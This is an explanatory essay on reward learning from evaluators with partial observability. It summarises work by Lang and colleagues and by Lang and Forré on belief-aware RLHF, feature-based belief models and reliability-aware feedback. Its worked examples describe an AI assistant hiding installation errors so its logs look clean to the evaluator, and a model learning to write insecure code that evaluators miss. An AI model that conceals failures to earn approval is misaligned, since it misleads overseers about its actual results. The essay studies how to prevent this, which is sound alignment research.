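Because rewards add up over time, the developers can sometimes tell apart outcomes that Anna can't. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant installs Python and may then install a library called NumPy. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log, so if the log mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped there or installed NumPy successfully.

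The developers can calculate the value of stopping from logs that Anna can't misread. They take the value of installing Python followed by a visible NumPy failure, subtract the value of the visible failure without Python, and add the value of doing nothing. Suppose Anna values the ambiguous log 0.5 more than stopping and gives silent success a probability of 10%. She must then value silent success 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

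Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. In this example, assuming 11% instead of 10% would give 4.5 instead of 5. Assuming 20%, which may seem only slightly wrong, would halve the answer to 2.5.

They also tested both examples with a simulated evaluator. The learning algorithm received her exact choice probabilities and, in the belief-aware version, her exact beliefs.

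| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard method | Belief-aware method | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Install openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops after the driver | Stop after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stops after Python | Installs normally | Install normally |
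| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Installs with a long, unwanted log | Installs normally | Install normally |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the standard method found it in none. Some ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The proof of concept therefore rests on the two NumPy cases, in a tiny environment with no real people.

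### Beliefs about features

For a realistic task, nobody could write down the table B, which has an entry for every possible sequence of events. People don't form such detailed beliefs anyway. Lang and Forré assume instead that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Their human belief model has four parts:

- a list of features;
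- the true strength λ of each feature in each piece of behaviour;
- the strength ε that the evaluator believes each feature to have in each observation;
- a set of permitted reward functions, which can express prior knowledge.

The true value of a piece of behaviour is the sum of λ × R over the features, and the evaluator's rating is the sum of ε × R. The main theory assumes she can give this rating as a number. A permitted change to the rewards therefore goes undetected if it leaves every rating the same. The ambiguity disappears if each combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed she saw. When every reward function is permitted, this condition is also necessary.

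Here is a simplified version of their example about code, with invented ratings.

| Code | True features | What Anna believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Valid, vulnerable | Valid, vulnerable | −3 |
| Block 2 | Valid, vulnerable | Valid | 2 |

Anna's rating of block 2 shows that validity is worth 2 to her, and block 1 then shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. Block 2 is therefore worth −3 to her, although she rated it 2. If she had rated only block 2, any value for vulnerabilities would fit her rating, including a positive one, and developers who picked a positive value would train a model to write insecure code. To infer her values, the developers need Anna to notice some vulnerabilities, though not all, and they need to know which ones she missed.

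Restricting the permitted rewards reduces the feedback needed, but a false restriction can lead to wrong conclusions. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that vary in four features, and four suitable stories are enough to find out what she likes. If we assume that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three stories are enough, even if none of them is scary. But if the child likes both, this assumption would lead us to infer that she dislikes scary stories.

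### Covering an unknown belief model

Developers don't know the true belief model, so Lang and Forré ask for one broad enough to cover it. A model covers the true one if, for every reward permitted in the true model, it permits one that produces the same true values and ratings. They prove that if a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any permitted reward in it that reproduces the ratings gives the correct value for all behaviour.

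The covering model can use different concepts from the evaluator's. Suppose it treats memory errors and leaked passwords as separate features, while Anna thinks only of vulnerabilities. Giving each of the two features a reward of −5 reproduces her preferences, provided that her vulnerability feature is their sum, both in the code and in her beliefs about it. Lang and Forré prove that such a linear translation is enough for one model to cover another.

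The drawback of a broad covering model is that it is at least as ambiguous as the true model. If Anna notices memory errors but never leaked passwords, her feedback on memory errors still determines the reward for leaked passwords under the true model, because she dislikes all vulnerabilities equally. The broader model doesn't assume this, so it allows any reward for leaked passwords.

Lang and Forré calculate how prior knowledge can reduce this ambiguity. In their example, a robot hand moves around a 2 × 2 grid and should press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the permitted rewards can differ between mirror-image positions, a reward of 1 for pressing beside the button in one position and a reward of −1 for doing so in its mirror image cancel out in her expectations, and her feedback would never reveal either. If the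 rewards must be the same in positions that differ only by a rotation or reflection, and only pressing can earn a reward, no ambiguity remains.

### Building a belief model from a foundation model

To obtain a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data:

1. Let a capable model read the full behaviour, and use its internal activations as the true features λ.
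2. Adapt the model to understand only what the evaluator understands, and use its activations on her observations as the believed features ε.
3. Find weights on these believed features that predict the evaluator's ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to the capable model's activations to score the full behaviour.

There are three suggestions for the second step. If the evaluator lacks only information, the developers can show the same model only what she saw. If she lacks expertise, they can prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier version from its training, which may share more of her blind spots.

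The proposal draws on findings that language models represent many human concepts linearly, so a weighted sum of activations can recover them. These findings support the first step more than the second. Lang and Forré acknowledge that a model can imitate a person's answers without having similar internal representations. If the adapted model still represents the vulnerability that Anna missed, the third step will attribute her good rating partly to the vulnerability, which is the mistake the method was meant to prevent. The evaluator must also, at least some of the time, notice each kind of flaw that can occur. The theorems guarantee a correct result only if all these conditions hold. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

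### Assuming too much and assuming too little

If the developers in the code example assume that Anna saw everything, they treat the two blocks as identical, with an average rating of −0.5. If they have learned from other code that validity is worth 2, they infer that a vulnerability is worth −2.5 to her, half its true value of −5. If she misses nine vulnerabilities out of ten, they infer a value of only −0.5 for a vulnerability. More ratings of the same kind will only make them more certain of the wrong value.

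Developers could instead allow her to believe anything about each block. Perhaps she values vulnerabilities at +5 but saw none in either block, and gave block 1 a low rating because she thought it had a syntax error, which is worth −5 to her. This explanation fits both ratings, but so would any other value for vulnerabilities, because unrestricted beliefs can account for any choice. Lang and Forré describe an extreme case, a model with a single feature called "goodness". Its true strength is the true value of the behaviour, and its believed strength is the evaluator's rating. Such a model always fits, but the developers could write it down only if they already knew the values they were trying to infer.

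Unlike the first error, which gives a definite wrong answer, the second leaves several rewards compatible with the feedback. It does harm when a learning algorithm picks the wrong one, which can happen even if the algorithm has the evaluator's beliefs right. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two actions look the same to the evaluator and are equally good, and a third is better. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 1 and 2. The standard method gets this right. But if the evaluator thinks the first two actions equally likely, rewards of 5, −3 and 2 also fit the feedback, and a belief-aware algorithm that selected them would choose the first action. Averaging over the compatible rewards, with a prior that treats the first two actions alike, would again rank the third highest. Lang and colleagues leave open how an algorithm should choose among compatible rewards in general, or how it could act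 cautiously without choosing.

### Estimating reliability and preferences together

Some methods learn how far to trust each evaluator from the same comparisons that train the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe several that give each evaluator a single reliability parameter, the inverse of the temperature, which stays fixed across all contexts. A positive parameter can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. For example, Anna prefers a silent log to an honest report of failure, even when the silent log conceals a failure and is worth −5 and the report −4. No positive parameter makes her choice the more likely one. A negative parameter would, but it would also reverse her preferences where her beliefs are correct.

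*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true preference. The method assumes a true preference exists and estimates the preferences, their base rates and the matrices together by repeated maximum likelihood. It then gives more weight to reliable feedback when training the language model.

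Suppose Anna and a colleague each turn out to be right 90% of the time and Ben 60%, their errors are independent, and answers A and B start out equally likely. If Anna and her colleague prefer A and Ben prefers B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × 9 × (0.4/0.6), or 54 to 1.

Reversed preferences fit here too, because the annotators' verdicts are just as probable if we swap every true preference and relabel the confusion matrices and base rates to match. We can exclude this solution by assuming that most annotators are right more than half the time.

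That assumption doesn't help with false beliefs that annotators share, because comparing annotators reveals only errors on which they differ. If all three see the same log with no error messages and wrongly conclude that nothing failed, their agreement gives odds of 9 × 9 × 1.5, or about 120 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer.

Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap evaluations based on partial observations with expensive ones based on the full record. Suppose some annotators see the hidden error message and mark the assistant down, while those who see only the log approve. If both groups want the same thing from the assistant, the developers can use the difference between their ratings to estimate what the second group believed.
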